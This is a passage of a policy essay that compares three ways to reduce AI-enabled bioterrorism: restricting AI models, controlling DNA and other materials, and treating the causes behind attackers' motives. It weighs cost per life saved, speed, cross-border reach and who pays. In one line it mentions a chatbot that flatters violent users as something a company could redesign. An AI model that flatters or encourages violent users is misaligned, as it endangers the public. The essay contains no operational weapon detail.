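Righetti's figures make a strong case that treating causes is hard to target. They imply that, without AI, two or three people in the world each year would have the money and education and spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon. With AI, the number would be about five out of 220 million, which is too few for a school course or jobs programme to find.

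The cost of a broad programme is just as discouraging. If it cut attempts by 5 per cent, which may be optimistic, it would save an expected 700 lives a year in the AI scenario. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti takes from the US government, that is worth about $6 billion a year, or $28 for each of the 220 million people. Becoming a Man, by comparison, cost up to $2,000 per boy. Removing all the risk that AI adds would be worth about $100 billion a year, so a restriction that removed even a tenth of that risk could justify a much larger budget.

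However, about three quarters of the present risk comes from some 150,000 laboratory biologists, as the earlier table shows. They have employers, colleagues and often access to a university counselling service, so a confidential way to report worrying behaviour could cover many of them cheaply. AI would gradually take away this advantage by spreading the risk to millions of other people. Specific warnings would still help, since many attackers tell somebody about their plans.

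Critics also say that treating causes is slow, and they are right about poverty, political grievances and the upbringing of children. A model can go from harmless to dangerous in less time than a pupil takes to finish school. But therapy in Liberia changed behaviour within a few months, and a company can take just weeks to redesign a chatbot that flatters violent users. Motives can also change quickly without any programme. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. He also cites studies suggesting that news coverage of shootings and suicides inspires imitators, so more careful reporting might be a cheap way to prevent some attempts, though nobody has tested this for biological attacks.

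Bostrom's objection that one remaining attacker is enough is weaker if these estimates are right. With only about five attempts a year, each very unlikely to succeed, halving the number of attempts would roughly halve the yearly risk.

The best argument for treating causes is that it does good even if no catastrophe ever threatens. Becoming a Man seems to have more than paid for itself by reducing crime, and Indonesia's cash payments reduced suicide while supporting children's schooling. By contrast, a filter on virology questions has almost no value if nobody was going to misuse the answers. These wider benefits are a very good reason to fund such programmes, but they do not make the programmes a defence against catastrophe. The programmes bring their largest ordinary benefits in places such as poor parts of Chicago, which are not obviously where a future bioterrorist would live.

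Treating causes can threaten freedom as well. A government that looks for dangerous beliefs may end up monitoring people because of their politics or religion, and one that can order psychiatric treatment may use that power against its opponents. Voluntary programmes largely avoid this danger, but the most determined attackers would refuse to take part.

### Speed, reach, durability and who pays

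The table separates controls on physical materials from restrictions on AI models, because their costs are so different.

| | Restricting AI models | Controlling physical materials | Treating causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months for a company's own model, longer for laws | Months to years | Weeks to months for one person, years or decades for a society |
| Reach across borders | Wide, until attackers can get an equally good foreign or open-weight model | Good only if every country with suppliers takes part | Mostly local, though online services can reach further |
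| Durability as AI improves | Poor once open-weight models catch up | Fair, if screening improves too | Good, because it does not depend on what AI can do |
| Who pays | AI companies and their honest users | Suppliers, laboratories and regulators | Mostly taxpayers and charities |

A company can change its own model quickly, but governments usually act more slowly. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

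National borders limit every strategy. Both the Biden and Trump administrations made federal research money conditional on buying DNA from suppliers that screen orders, but Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that screening must become law and that countries must harmonise their rules to close loopholes. A prevention programme in one country does not stop an attacker in another from starting an epidemic that could reach both.

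Better AI also weakens some controls on materials. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against a list of known dangers will miss sequences that future AI systems design. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* presents such controls as a way to buy time for other defences, which is a more realistic aim than permanent protection. Treating causes, by contrast, becomes more valuable as AI improves. A 5 per cent cut in attempts would save about 100 expected lives a year at Righetti's baseline and about 700 in his AI scenario, where each attempt is more dangerous.

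Those who pay to prevent a catastrophe often receive little of the benefit. An AI company that refuses a dangerous request loses a little business and protects people everywhere, including its competitors' customers. A city that pays for counselling benefits from fewer robberies, but if the counselling also prevented a pandemic, nearly all the lives saved would be elsewhere. Companies and cities will therefore tend to spend too little on preventing catastrophes unless national governments, alone or together, share the cost.
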